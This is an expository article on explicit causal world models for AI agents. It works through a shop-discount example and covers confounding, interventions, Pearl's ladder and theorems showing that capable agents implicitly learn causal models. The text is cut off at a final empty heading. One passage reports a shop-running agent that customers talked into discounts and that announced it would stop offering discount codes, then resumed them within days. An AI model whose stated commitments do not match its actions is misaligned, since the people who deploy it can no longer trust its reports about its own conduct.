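# Explicit causal world models inside general-purpose AI agents

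## Causal graphs, agents and a worked example

An explicit causal world model is a written description of cause and effect that an artificial intelligence (AI) system stores as a separate object and uses to choose actions. It is usually a causal graph, a diagram of variables with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Most AI systems have no such model. Whatever they have learned about causes is stored in the weights of a neural network, where people can examine it only indirectly. Some researchers argue that systems that act in the world would be easier to check and correct if they kept part of this knowledge in a form that people and ordinary programs can read. The proposal combines work on AI agents with the mathematics of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed since the 1990s.

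### Agents and their world models

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text. By itself it only produces words. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to things it can change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a model inside a control loop (act, look at the result, act again), together with an interface, a stored state and a set of permissions. On this definition, the same model with wider permissions is a different agent. That seems right, since a weak model with broad permissions can do more damage than a strong one with none. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an agent more loosely, as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach its goals.

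Shops have become a favourite test for such agents. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent could search the web, message customers and change the prices at the checkout. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. When an employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. In April 2026 the trade publication Blooloop reported that Andon Labs had opened a full retail store in the city, where an agent named Luna had chosen the products, prices and opening hours and hired the human staff.

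A general-purpose agent needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict how its surroundings will change and how they will respond to its actions. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea's later history. The hand-built models of early AI could answer questions about blocks on a table but did not scale up. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that explicit representations only got in the way. Deep learning then revived the idea in the form of a model that a network might develop internally during training. Researchers still disagree about what a world model has to contain, how detailed it must be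 and how to tell whether a system has one.

A shop agent's world model must include at least the effect of a discount on sales. It seems that the agent could look this up in the sales records and, with enough of them, would be unlikely to get it wrong.

### A shop and its causal graph

Take a shop where somebody decides each morning whether to offer a discount. Four variables describe a day, and each takes the value 1 or 0. The season S is 1 in the busy season. The discount D is 1 if the shop offers one. Sales Y are 1 if they are high, and W is 1 if the shop has a stock-out, meaning that goods run out. The causal graph has four arrows:

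S → D, S → Y, D → Y, Y → W

The first arrow is there because the manager who used to set the discounts offered them mostly in the busy season. The second and third mean that season and discount each affect sales directly. The missing arrows are claims too. For example, no arrow runs from D to W, which means a discount can empty the shelves only by raising sales.

A causal graph shows each variable's direct causes but not how they affect it. Describing that requires a mechanism, the rule by which a variable's direct causes, together with chance, produce its value. In the shop example, each mechanism consists of a few probabilities.

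| Variable | Direct causes | Probability that the variable is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Season S | none | 0.5 |
| Discount D | S | 0.8 if S=1; 0.2 if S=0 |
| High sales Y | D and S | 0.8 if D=1, S=1; 0.7 if D=0, S=1; 0.3 if D=1, S=0; 0.2 if D=0, S=0 |
| Stock-out W | Y | 0.6 if Y=1; 0.1 if Y=0 |

Multiplying the four mechanisms gives the probability of any kind of day:

P(S, D, Y, W) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(Y | D, S) × P(W | Y)

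A busy-season day with a discount, high sales and a stock-out therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.192.

A causal graph with probabilities of this sort is a causal Bayesian network. A structural causal model requires more detail. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts: the variables inside the model, a set of background variables determined by factors outside it, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a function for each inside variable that computes it from its direct causes and the background variables that affect it. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else. For sales in the shop, one suitable function takes a random number U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and makes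 sales high whenever U is below the figure in the table.

### What an agent learns from the records

Suppose the manager has run the shop for 1,000 days and the days came out exactly in proportion.

| | Discount days | of which high sales | Other days | of which high sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy season | 400 | 320 | 100 | 70 |
| Slow season | 100 | 30 | 400 | 80 |
| All days | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |

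An agent now takes over and reads in the bottom row that sales were high on 70% of discount days and 30% of other days, a gap of 40 percentage points. If it treats this gap as the effect of a discount, it will overestimate the effect fourfold. A discount raises the chance of high sales by only ten points in each season, from 70% to 80% in the busy season and from 20% to 30% in the slow season. The rest of the gap arises because four out of five discount days fell in the busy season, when sales tend to be high anyway, compared with one in five of the other days.

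The season is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together whether or not either affects the other. To find what happens when the agent sets the discount itself, one has to weight the seasons by how often they occur, and to use the same weights for both options:

- with a discount every day: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55
- with no discount on any day: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

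The gap is 0.10, a quarter of the 0.40 the agent calculated from the records. Ten times as many days of records would still give 0.40, only more precisely.

The error can cost money. Suppose a day of high sales brings in 100 more in profit than an ordinary day, and a discount costs 20 in margin. The agent estimates that a daily discount gains 40, which would make it a good policy, but the actual gain is 10, so the policy loses 10 a day.

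In the shop example the agent at least gets the direction right, but an agent can also get it wrong. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everybody else. Age also affects recovery, but the agent cannot see patients' ages. When the model's one free parameter is set to 0.1, the records show 37.5% of patients recovering on the second treatment and none on the first. Yet if the whole population received the first treatment, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everyone received the second. An agent that ranked the treatments by the records would pick the worse one.

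Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which giving everyone the recommended drug lowers survival. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and the drug helps them but harms the rest. Nearly all of the resistant patients also have high blood pressure, for which doctors usually prescribe the drug. Among patients who took it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, because those who took it were mostly resistant. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. The example is invented, with convenient numbers, so it cannot show how often real records mislead by this much, but it does show that a gap in recorded outcomes can differ from the effect of acting in size and even in sign.

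### Interventions

The calculation that gave 0.55 and 0.45 is an instance of a general rule. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. When the agent imposes a discount, the season no longer has any say in whether there is one, and the arrow from S to D disappears. The other mechanisms stay as they were. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the standard formula for this, the truncated factorisation:

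P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), multiplying over every variable Vᵢ outside X

Here v assigns a value to every variable, and paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's direct causes. The formula holds for any v that agrees with x, and any other v has probability zero. The formula is the product of all the mechanisms except those that the intervention overrides.

In the shop example, do(D = 1) removes P(D | S), leaving P(S) × P(Y | D=1, S) × P(W | Y). The probability of a day with busy season, discount, high sales and stock-out rises from 0.192 to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. Adding the probabilities of all the days with high sales gives 0.55. The probability of a stock-out, further down the graph, can be calculated the same way. In the records, stock-outs occur on 45% of discount days and 25% of other days. The calculated probability is 37.5% if the discount is imposed and 32.5% if it is withheld.

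This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. If customers came to expect a discount every day and stopped responding to it, the mechanism for sales would have changed and 0.55 would be wrong. The second is that the graph is correct. The records fit equally well with an arrow from D to S, since P(S) × P(D | S) equals P(D) × P(S | D). With the arrow in that direction, the formula would keep the link between discount and busy season, and the answer for do(D = 1) would be 0.70. Nobody thinks a discount causes the busy season, so the choice is easy in the shop. It may be harder with less familiar variables, and for some graphs the records do not determine the effect at all.

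### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system like this into three levels, which he also calls the rungs of a ladder. The lowest level, seeing, includes the question of how likely high sales are given that there is a discount today, which is P(Y=1 | D=1) = 0.70. The next level, doing, includes the question of how likely high sales are if the agent imposes a discount, which is P(Y=1 | do(D=1)) = 0.55.

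The top level, imagining, covers counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. Suppose that yesterday was a slow-season day with a discount and high sales. Would sales have been high without the discount? As *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes, questions about doing typically concern the future, while counterfactuals concern events that have already occurred. The calculation must therefore use yesterday's observed sales. Under the sales function described earlier, high sales on such a day mean that U was below 0.3. Without the discount, sales would have been high only if U was below 0.2, so the probability is 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. A different function could match every figure in the table of mechanisms and still give another answer, so this level requires a structural causal model, not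 just probabilities. No experiment could settle the question directly either, because nobody can rerun yesterday without the discount.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from a lower level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. The levels also correspond to branches of machine learning. In their version of the usual table, Park and Lee put supervised and unsupervised learning beside seeing. They put bandit algorithms, which learn by trying actions and observing the rewards, beside doing, and list nothing beside imagining.

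### Why the error matters more for a system that acts

A program that only forecasts sales is right to use the 70% and 30% figures as long as the manager keeps setting discounts in the old way. It does not need to know that the figures reflect the season, and correcting them to 55% and 45% would make its forecasts worse. The original figures become misleading when they are used to choose discounts, because that choice changes the pattern that produced them.

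An agent's discount policy also changes the next set of records. An agent may follow a rule such as "discount only in the busy season", which replaces the old mechanism for D with a new one instead of fixing D at a single value. Richens and Everitt call this a soft intervention. Under that rule, the shop would have high sales on 80% of discount days and 20% of other days, a gap of 0.60. Under the opposite rule, discounting only in the slow season, the figures would be 30% and 70%, and discounts would look harmful. Under both rules, a discount raises the probability of high sales by 0.10. An agent that began with the manager's records and then concentrated its discounts in the busy season, where they seemed to work well, would collect records that appeared to support its mistaken belief more and more strongly.

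A system can also mistakenly treat its own action as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will hold the prize. But when the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats the pick as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and propose treating the system's own actions as interventions and only the environment's responses as evidence.

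The same problem can arise in the shop. If an agent without a calendar imposes a discount and then treats it as evidence about the season, as it would a discount in the records, it will put the probability of the busy season at 0.8 and may order stock to match. The agent's own decision is not evidence about the season, so the probability should stay at 0.5. A calendar solves the problem because, once the agent can observe the common cause, seeing a discount and imposing one lead to the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about their boxes. How much this helps in practice depends on how often the agent can observe the relevant common cause. A manager's hunch about a coming busy week, for example, would not be in any log.

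Current agents are misled by such patterns. Researchers at Binghamton University and two other American universities, in *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), tested language-model agents with and without a memory of past tasks. In one household example, when the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and the right action is also to go to the microwave. The type of task explains both, but the agent can pick up the shortcut of going to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one.

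With one language model on a set of simulated household tasks, adding a memory system called AriGraph raised accuracy from 51.9% to 86.2%. On questions that contained a misleading pattern due to an unrecorded common cause, the share of reasoning that relied on the pattern rose from 7.3% to 77.4%. The researchers chose these questions to expose the fault, so the second pair of figures doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They also used the order and structure of the logs to infer which patterns were misleading, so they may have misclassified some real causes, though labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise. They also note that an agent's actions are recorded in its memory, so one error can supply evidence for the next.

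Unlike a forecaster, a system that acts can run an experiment. It can toss a coin each morning and discount on heads. The season then has no influence on the discount, and the new records will show 55% against 45%, though measuring a gap that small takes many days. Without such an experiment, even people have trouble telling what worked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the company's shop experiment, in which it put a second agent in charge of the shopkeeper and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But over the same phase Anthropic had also brought in newer models, better tools and stricter instructions, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

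## What makes a world model explicit

An agent could make the right discount decision without a model that a person can read. If the manager had set discounts by coin toss, a neural network trained on enough of the records would learn that a discount adds about ten points, and it could choose well with that knowledge stored only in its weights. Whether a world model is explicit depends on how the agent stores its knowledge, so an explicit model can still be wrong.

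Existing usage does little to clarify what "explicit" means, because "world model" is itself a loose term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and even policies, the rules agents use to pick actions. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that it covers three different things: a predictor of what comes next, a compressed representation of what the agent observes, and a causal model that supports interventions.

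### Three conditions

An explicit world model is a distinct object, such as a file or a table, that someone can copy, read and replace without changing the rest of the agent. Its parts have meanings that a person can check. In the shop example, anyone with a calendar and the sales log can verify what S and Y stand for and count how often sales were high. The model is also action-guiding, meaning that its predictions determine what the agent does.

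Checking the last condition, that the agent uses the model to make decisions, requires editing the model and not just reading it. With the shop's profits and costs, a discount is worth offering only if it raises the chance of high sales by more than 20 percentage points. In the graph the effect is 10 points, so an agent that relies on the graph will not offer the discount. If someone edits the sales mechanism so that the effect becomes 30 points, the agent should start offering discounts. If its behavior doesn't change, it is not using the graph for this decision. Changing the effect from 10 to 15 points would not test this, because the agent should not offer the discount in either case.

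*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes a task in which a language model reads a list of fruit names, produced by a random walk over a hidden map, and must then name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. The paper treats working out the map and using it to answer as separate achievements, and says that a language model contains a world model only if the internal representation contributes causally to its predictions.

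Each of the three conditions can hold without the other two. A video generator on its own server is a distinct object, even if nobody can interpret its internal numbers and the agent never calls it. An agent that grants a discount and afterwards writes "this will bring the customer back" makes a claim a person can check, but it may have no stored model behind the claim and may have decided on other grounds. A network that predicts and acts with the same weights may have an implicit world model, whose predictions steer every action although no part of the model is separate or readable.

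Agents may not use a world model even when it is accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents in four game and robot tasks try out actions in a copy of their current environment before committing to them. They also gave the agents a video generator for questions about images. Some agents called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. In the game and robot tasks, where the copy followed the real rules, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with access to the copy than without it. Newer models have overtaken the ones in the study, so the rates may be out of date.

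A causal graph pasted into a prompt can fail in the same way. It is a separate piece of text with readable arrows, but the language model may still choose discounts as it did before. For example, *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) gives some agents the true causal graph but does not treat their results as an upper bound on success.

A designer can make the graph harder to ignore by having an ordinary program do the calculation. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) recommends a loop in which the language model proposes an action, a symbolic component checks it against the written model, and the agent carries it out only if it passes. In the shop, the program would calculate that a discount loses money and block it. The graph would then guide the agent's actions, at least by ruling some out.

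### Knowledge graphs and written reasoning

Many agents already keep a graph, but it is usually a knowledge graph rather than a causal one. Its nodes stand for things such as customers, products or events, and its labelled edges stand for relations between them. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that use such graphs as long-term memory, and lists four basic operations on a memory: write, read, update and delete. A shop agent might record that a customer asked for a discount, that a purchase followed, and that discounts are associated with high sales.

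Such a memory can meet all three conditions, since it is a distinct object, people can read it, and the agent may well act on what it retrieves. But it has no way to represent interventions, so it is explicit without being a causal model. Updating the discount node records that the shop now has a discount, whereas the expression do(D = 1) represents what would happen if someone imposed a discount, without changing the records.

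Yang and colleagues include causal relations among the possible edges, so the memory may hold the statement "discount causes high sales". The agent can retrieve that statement but cannot calculate 0.55 from it alone. The calculation also requires the mechanism for sales, the frequency of each season, and the rule that intervening on D removes the arrow from S to D. Adding these would make this part of the memory a causal graph.

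A written chain of reasoning can look more like a causal model than a knowledge graph does. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a language model to predict how computer environments respond to an agent. The model writes out its reasoning before each prediction. In one example, the agent requests data from a local web server and passes the reply to a formatting program. The model writes that Node.js is missing, so the server never started, so nothing is listening on the port, so the request fails silently, so the formatter receives empty input and raises a particular error.

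A person can check every link in that chain, but the chain was written for one prediction. Deleting a link afterwards doesn't change the weights that produced it, and the model may write a different chain the next time it gets a similar question. If the agent saved its chains to a file and consulted them later, the file would be a separate object, but most reasoning traces aren't used this way.

It is harder to tell whether the written reasoning guides action. The Qwen team gave a related model further training in prediction and compared its work before and after. One task was to repair a mailing-list server that rejected incoming mail. Before the training, the model predicted that the mail program picks a delivery route before checking whether the recipient exists, and it adjusted routes until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the program checks the recipient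 first, and it fixed the list of recipients.

On the benchmark that included this task, the share of correct written predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the success rate rose from 33.25% to 39.55%. The team regards the improved predictions as direct evidence of what caused the higher success rate, but the same training could have improved both separately. A better test would be to alter a prediction mid-reasoning and see whether the next action changes.

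### Simulators and program code

Neural simulators usually fall short on readability. The Dreamer family, for example, learns a compact internal state from what an agent senses and trains the agent's behaviour on imagined sequences of events. Kori and Russo note that these learned states need not have any causal or semantic interpretation. In their example, two models of a tabletop hold a red block and a blue block in opposite slots but make identical predictions. A reader cannot interpret a slot until somebody has worked out which block it holds. Video simulators produce pictures that anyone can understand, but the rules that generate those pictures remain in the weights.

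A simulator can also accept actions as input and still fail to predict their effects. Kori and Russo explain that its prediction for an action equals the result of an intervention only if three conditions hold. The data must cover the action in the situations of interest. The outcomes recorded for the action must be those that would follow from setting it deliberately. Finally, either the actions must have been chosen at random or the model's state must account for every common cause of action and outcome. Otherwise the simulator only predicts what tends to accompany the action.

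A simulator trained on the manager's records without a calendar would therefore reproduce the misleading 40-point gap. A person might notice from the list of inputs that the calendar is missing. If the calendar were an input but the network had learned to ignore it, a person would have to test the network to find the fault. In a causal graph, the same fault would be visible as a missing arrow from S to Y.

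Language models trained as simulators are a mixed case because they may or may not be separate from the agent. The one in *Qwen-AgentWorld* takes a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, and returns the text that the environment would produce. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phone apps. On the paper's own benchmark, the larger version scored 58.71 out of 100, against 58.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some of the paper's experiments use the simulator to train a different agent, which keeps the world model separate from the agent. Another set trains one network both to predict and to act, so the two are no longer separate.

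People can read and edit one part of this simulator, the prompt, which describes the starting state in plain text, including the installed packages and the free disk space. One prompt sets the free space to 2 GB and specifies that a large installation must download normally and then fail while unpacking. The rules that lead from one state to the next are in the weights, except where the prompt specifies them.

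*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) also writes down some of those rules. Its simulator is a language model with access to a structured record of the current state and to transition rules reconstructed from real interactions. It is instructed to read the state, test which rules apply, and cite what it relied on when it submits a change. A person can check the cited rules one by one, but the language model still has to interpret new actions and decide which evidence is sufficient, so "partly explicit" seems a fair description.

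Program code can put the whole model in writing. The mechanism for sales in the shop takes one line, with U again a random number between 0 and 1:

Y = 1 if U < 0.2 + 0.1 × D + 0.5 × S, otherwise 0

This reproduces all four probabilities in the table of mechanisms. An agent can run such a program many times to compare plans, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* mentions a system that translates game rules into Python simulators for that purpose. Code behaves predictably and is easy to verify, but it suits only environments whose behaviour a person or a learning method can write down, which would be hard to do for a search engine.

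Readable code isn't necessarily causal either. The line "Y = 1 if U < 0.3 + 0.4 × D, otherwise 0" is just as clear and matches the totals in the manager's records, but it overstates the effect of a discount fourfold. The program's layout also matters, because carrying out do(D = 1) means replacing the line that sets D and leaving the others as they are. This is easy only if the program sets each variable in one place.

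### What current agents have

A general-purpose agent needs to know about more than cause and effect. Upreti and colleagues divide its world model into seven components. For each component, they describe its state in current language-model agents and the form it could take outside the network's weights.

| Component | What it covers | In current agents | Explicit form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Facts about the world | Implicit in weights, partly unreliable | Knowledge graph |
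| Tool and action model | What each tool requires, does and can be relied on for | Descriptions in ordinary language | Specification in a formal planning language |
| Environment dynamics | How the environment responds to actions | Based on what tools return | State machine or learned dynamics |
| Self-model | The agent's abilities, limits and uncertainty | Fragmentary | Register of capabilities |
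| Other-agent model | Users, other agents, adversaries | Implicit and partial | Explicit models of agents or opponents |
| Task model | The intended goal as against the literal request | Reconstructed at each call | Maintained statement of the goal |
| Causal model | Cause and effect, for counterfactuals | Largely absent | Structural causal graph |

They attribute much of the difficulty to an agent's knowledge being scattered across prompts, weights, databases, tools and the code that runs its loop, which makes it hard to inspect and update. A shop agent might have its discount policy in the prompt, a customer's history in a database and its beliefs about demand in the weights. An owner who wanted to correct its view of discounts would not know which of these to change.

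The researchers filled in the table from their own judgement of the field, without testing agents. One entry, learned dynamics, fits the three conditions poorly because it can be a neural network that is separate from the agent but unreadable.

The rows also overlap. Upreti and colleagues themselves call models of what tools do a special case of causal models. An agent with a formal specification of its "set discount" tool has explicit causal knowledge of how the command changes the checkout price, but it may have none of how the price affects sales. The phrase "largely absent" seems most accurate for these later effects, which no tool's documentation describes.

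There are exceptions. *CauProphet* (2026) describes ADAM, an earlier agent that plays the video game Minecraft. ADAM learns and verifies causal relationships by intervening in the game, collects them in a causal graph and uses the graph to plan. From this description, ADAM appears to meet all three conditions, although a game is far more orderly than a shop.

### Labels without content

A graph full of sensible English words can still contain very little. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this objection in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, where he mocked "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. According to a summary by Ireson-Paine, he spent three pages on the abuse of "is a" links in semantic networks, the forerunners of today's knowledge graphs.

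A network of that kind might record that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing such names with meaningless symbols and seeing whether the programmer still admired the system. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the network records that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which is much less impressive. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, extends the test to all the names at once and observes that deleted names "don't grow back".

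*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) finds the habit still present in claims that IBM's Watson program "understands" language, and in benchmarks named after the abilities they are supposed to measure. "World model" may be another case, since Kori and Russo complain that the phrase often "names an ambition more than a well-specified object".

On its own, the shop's graph fails McDermott's test. If its variables were renamed G1 to G4, the graph and its probabilities could equally describe a clinic where age affects treatment and recovery, treatment affects recovery, and recovery affects discharge.

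A stranger could work out what each variable means if the variables were tied to the world, with G1 taking its value from the calendar, G2 from the price setting at the checkout, G3 from the sales log and G4 from the stock count. *Truly Part of You* makes a similar point about beavers. Somebody who has watched a beaver chew a log will recognise the next one whatever people call it, because the belief is connected to experience and to other knowledge.

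Suppose someone adds a node for customer loyalty, L, and replaces the arrow from discount to sales with two arrows, D → L and L → Y. Nobody measures loyalty and no other variable depends on it, so the data can't show how strong each arrow is, even though the graph now seems to explain why discounts work. A discount might raise the probability of loyalty by 0.2 and loyalty might raise the probability of high sales by 0.5, or the two figures might be swapped. Both versions give a total effect of 0.10 and can match every probability in the shop's original table. They differ only in what would happen if the shop made customers loyal by some other means, which is what a reader who sees the label is likely to ask.

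A node can get its content from a direct measurement, from mechanisms that connect it to several measured variables, or from both. If loyalty also affected how often customers returned and how many joined a membership scheme, data on both would limit the values of loyalty that fit, even without a direct measurement of it.

Language models respond to the labels themselves, a difficulty McDermott did not face. An agent that reads "discount → sales" in its prompt may rely on what it learned about discounts in training and ignore the numbers beside the arrow. McDermott's test can help here too, by renaming the nodes, keeping their links to the calendar, the checkout and the logs, and checking whether the agent still makes the same decisions. If its decisions change, the labels were probably influencing them more than the graph was.

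## Causal models that capable agents already contain implicitly

An agent that stores no explicit causal graph may still have learned the information one would contain. Richens and Everitt, two researchers at Google DeepMind, proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that keeps choosing well when the causes in its environment change must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training. Later papers extend the proof to other kinds of agent. These results could be used to argue for building explicit models, but the strength of that argument depends on what the proofs assume and in what sense the agent "has" the model.

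### What the theorems assume

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision for a known payoff. The decision may affect the payoff directly, but it must not affect anything else that the payoff depends on. Labelling a photograph meets this condition because the label does not change what the photograph shows, while setting a discount violates it because the discount changes sales, which affect profit.

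A different decision in the shop does qualify. Suppose the manager still sets the discounts, and the agent only decides each morning whether to call in an extra assistant. The assistant gains the shop 50 if sales are high, loses it 50 otherwise, and does not affect sales. The agent should call one in whenever the probability of high sales is above one half.

The agent must also choose well after interventions on any variable in the environment. The theorems use local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as fixing it at one value or swapping its 0s and 1s. They also use mixtures, in which chance decides which of several local interventions takes place. The agent knows which intervention or mixture it faces but gets no practice under the new conditions. Knowing about the change makes its task easier, so an agent that had to detect it would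 need at least as much knowledge.

The variables have to include every common cause, including any the agent can't observe. The best choice must also depend on how the environment behaves. If calling in an assistant were the best choice on every kind of day, the agent could do it every morning without knowing anything about the shop.

Under these conditions, a perfect agent's choices determine the causal graph and all its probabilities for every variable upstream of the payoff. This holds in almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but leaves its average exactly the same. In the shop, the theorem covers season, discount and sales, but not stock-outs, because they do not affect what an assistant earns.

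### Reading probabilities off the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure that someone could carry out on the shop. Suppose a tester wants to know what the agent has learned about discounts in the slow season. The tester tells the agent that with probability q it will be a slow-season day with a discount, and that otherwise a large order will guarantee high sales.

When q is 0, high sales are certain and the agent calls in the assistant. When q is 1, the probability of high sales is 0.3 and it does not. Somewhere in between, its choice flips. At that point the two options are equally good, so the probability of high sales must be one half:

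0.3 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.714

The tester does not know the 0.3 but can calculate it from the observed flip, as 1 − 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.3. The same method gives the other three probabilities in the sales mechanism. On busy-season days the agent would call in the assistant anyway, so the tester mixes in days on which sales are certain to be low.

| Day fixed by the tester | Mixed with | Choice flips at q = | Recovered probability of high sales |
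|---|---|---|---|
| Slow season, discount | certain high sales | 0.714 | 0.3 |
| Slow season, no discount | certain high sales | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| Busy season, discount | certain low sales | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Busy season, no discount | certain low sales | 0.714 | 0.7 |

The discount changes the probability of high sales even when the season is fixed, so there is an arrow from D to Y. The season also changes that probability when the discount is fixed, so there is an arrow from S to Y.

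The tester then finds the direction of the arrow between the season (S) and the discount (D), which the manager's records could not establish. If the season is fixed as busy and the manager sets the discount as usual, the flip shows that high sales have a probability of 0.78. The tester already knows that this probability is 0.8 with a discount and 0.7 without, and can solve 0.7 + 0.1 × x = 0.78 to find that the manager offers a discount with probability 0.8. In the slow season the manager offers one with probability 0.2, so an arrow runs from S to D. Fixing the discount instead shows that the busy season has a probability of 0.5 with or without a discount, so no arrow runs from D to S.

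The tester observes only whether the agent calls in an assistant. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that how this one variable responds reveals every causal relation upstream of the payoff, including those between unobserved variables.

### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents are not perfect, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. An agent's regret is the expected payoff it loses by not making the best choice. If the regret stays below a small bound under all the interventions, the procedure still recovers a causal model, and the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to the bound. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may omit arrows for weak causal effects.

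In the shop, the arrow from discount to sales is at risk. If the agent's regret can be as high as 5, a tenth of the 50 at stake, it may choose either way whenever the probability of high sales is between 0.45 and 0.55. Its choice may therefore flip too early or too late. Even if it flips at the correct points, a tester who knows only the bound has to allow for an error. For the slow season, the tester can put the probability of high sales between 0.23 and 0.37 with a discount, and between 0.12 and 0.28 without one.

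These ranges overlap, and so do the ranges for the busy season, so the discount may have no effect and the procedure leaves out its arrow. The procedure easily keeps the arrow from season to sales, because on discount days the busy-season range is 0.72 to 0.88. An agent can therefore staff the shop well without its choices revealing whether discounts work.

The constant of proportionality can also be large. The tester found the manager's discount rate by dividing by 0.1, the effect of a discount on sales, so an error of 0.01 in the probability of high sales becomes an error of 0.1 in the discount rate. Errors can grow this way wherever the procedure has to use a weak effect to estimate a variable further upstream.

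Richens and Everitt tried a simplified procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a two-option decision and two hidden variables, with an arrow from one variable to the other in a random direction. They set the regret bound relative to the difference in expected payoff between the options. At a bound of 30%, the procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with an expected 50% from guessing.

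This result shows that the procedure works even when the agent chooses imperfectly, but not that any trained system contains a causal model. The simulated agent was just a calculation of the best option, with a random choice whenever the worse option stayed within the bound. The simulation also had only two variables.

The converse of the theorem is that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret. Neither direction ensures that an agent will acquire the model. If the training data fit several causal graphs and nothing else distinguishes them, no method can guarantee low regret under all the interventions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem that is implicit in adapting to new conditions.

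### Goals over many steps

Most agents take many actions in a row, and each action changes what they face next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies this case in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Every state can be reached from every other, and the transition probabilities (the chance that a given action in one state leads to another) stay fixed. The agent receives goals made up of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

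The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that succeeds at longer sequences must have learned a more accurate model. Even an optimal agent need not have learned any of these probabilities if it pursues only immediate goals.

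The method again gives the agent two options. In a shop version, the agent would say whether high sales will occur on at most k of ten slow-season days or on more than k, and then run those days with a discount. If the true probability of high sales on such a day is 0.3, the agent should pick "more than k" for k up to 2 and "at most k" from k = 3. The value of k at which it switches gives a rough estimate of the probability it has learned.

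Richens and colleagues tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. These results are better evidence about learned systems than the earlier simulations, although the environment was still tiny.

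The recovered model is only partly causal. It includes the effects of the agent's own actions but does not determine the causal relations between variables that change in the same step. For example, if the shop's state each day consists of the season and the discount, the model leaves the direction of the arrow between them as uncertain as it was in the manager's records. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

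### Decisions that change the environment

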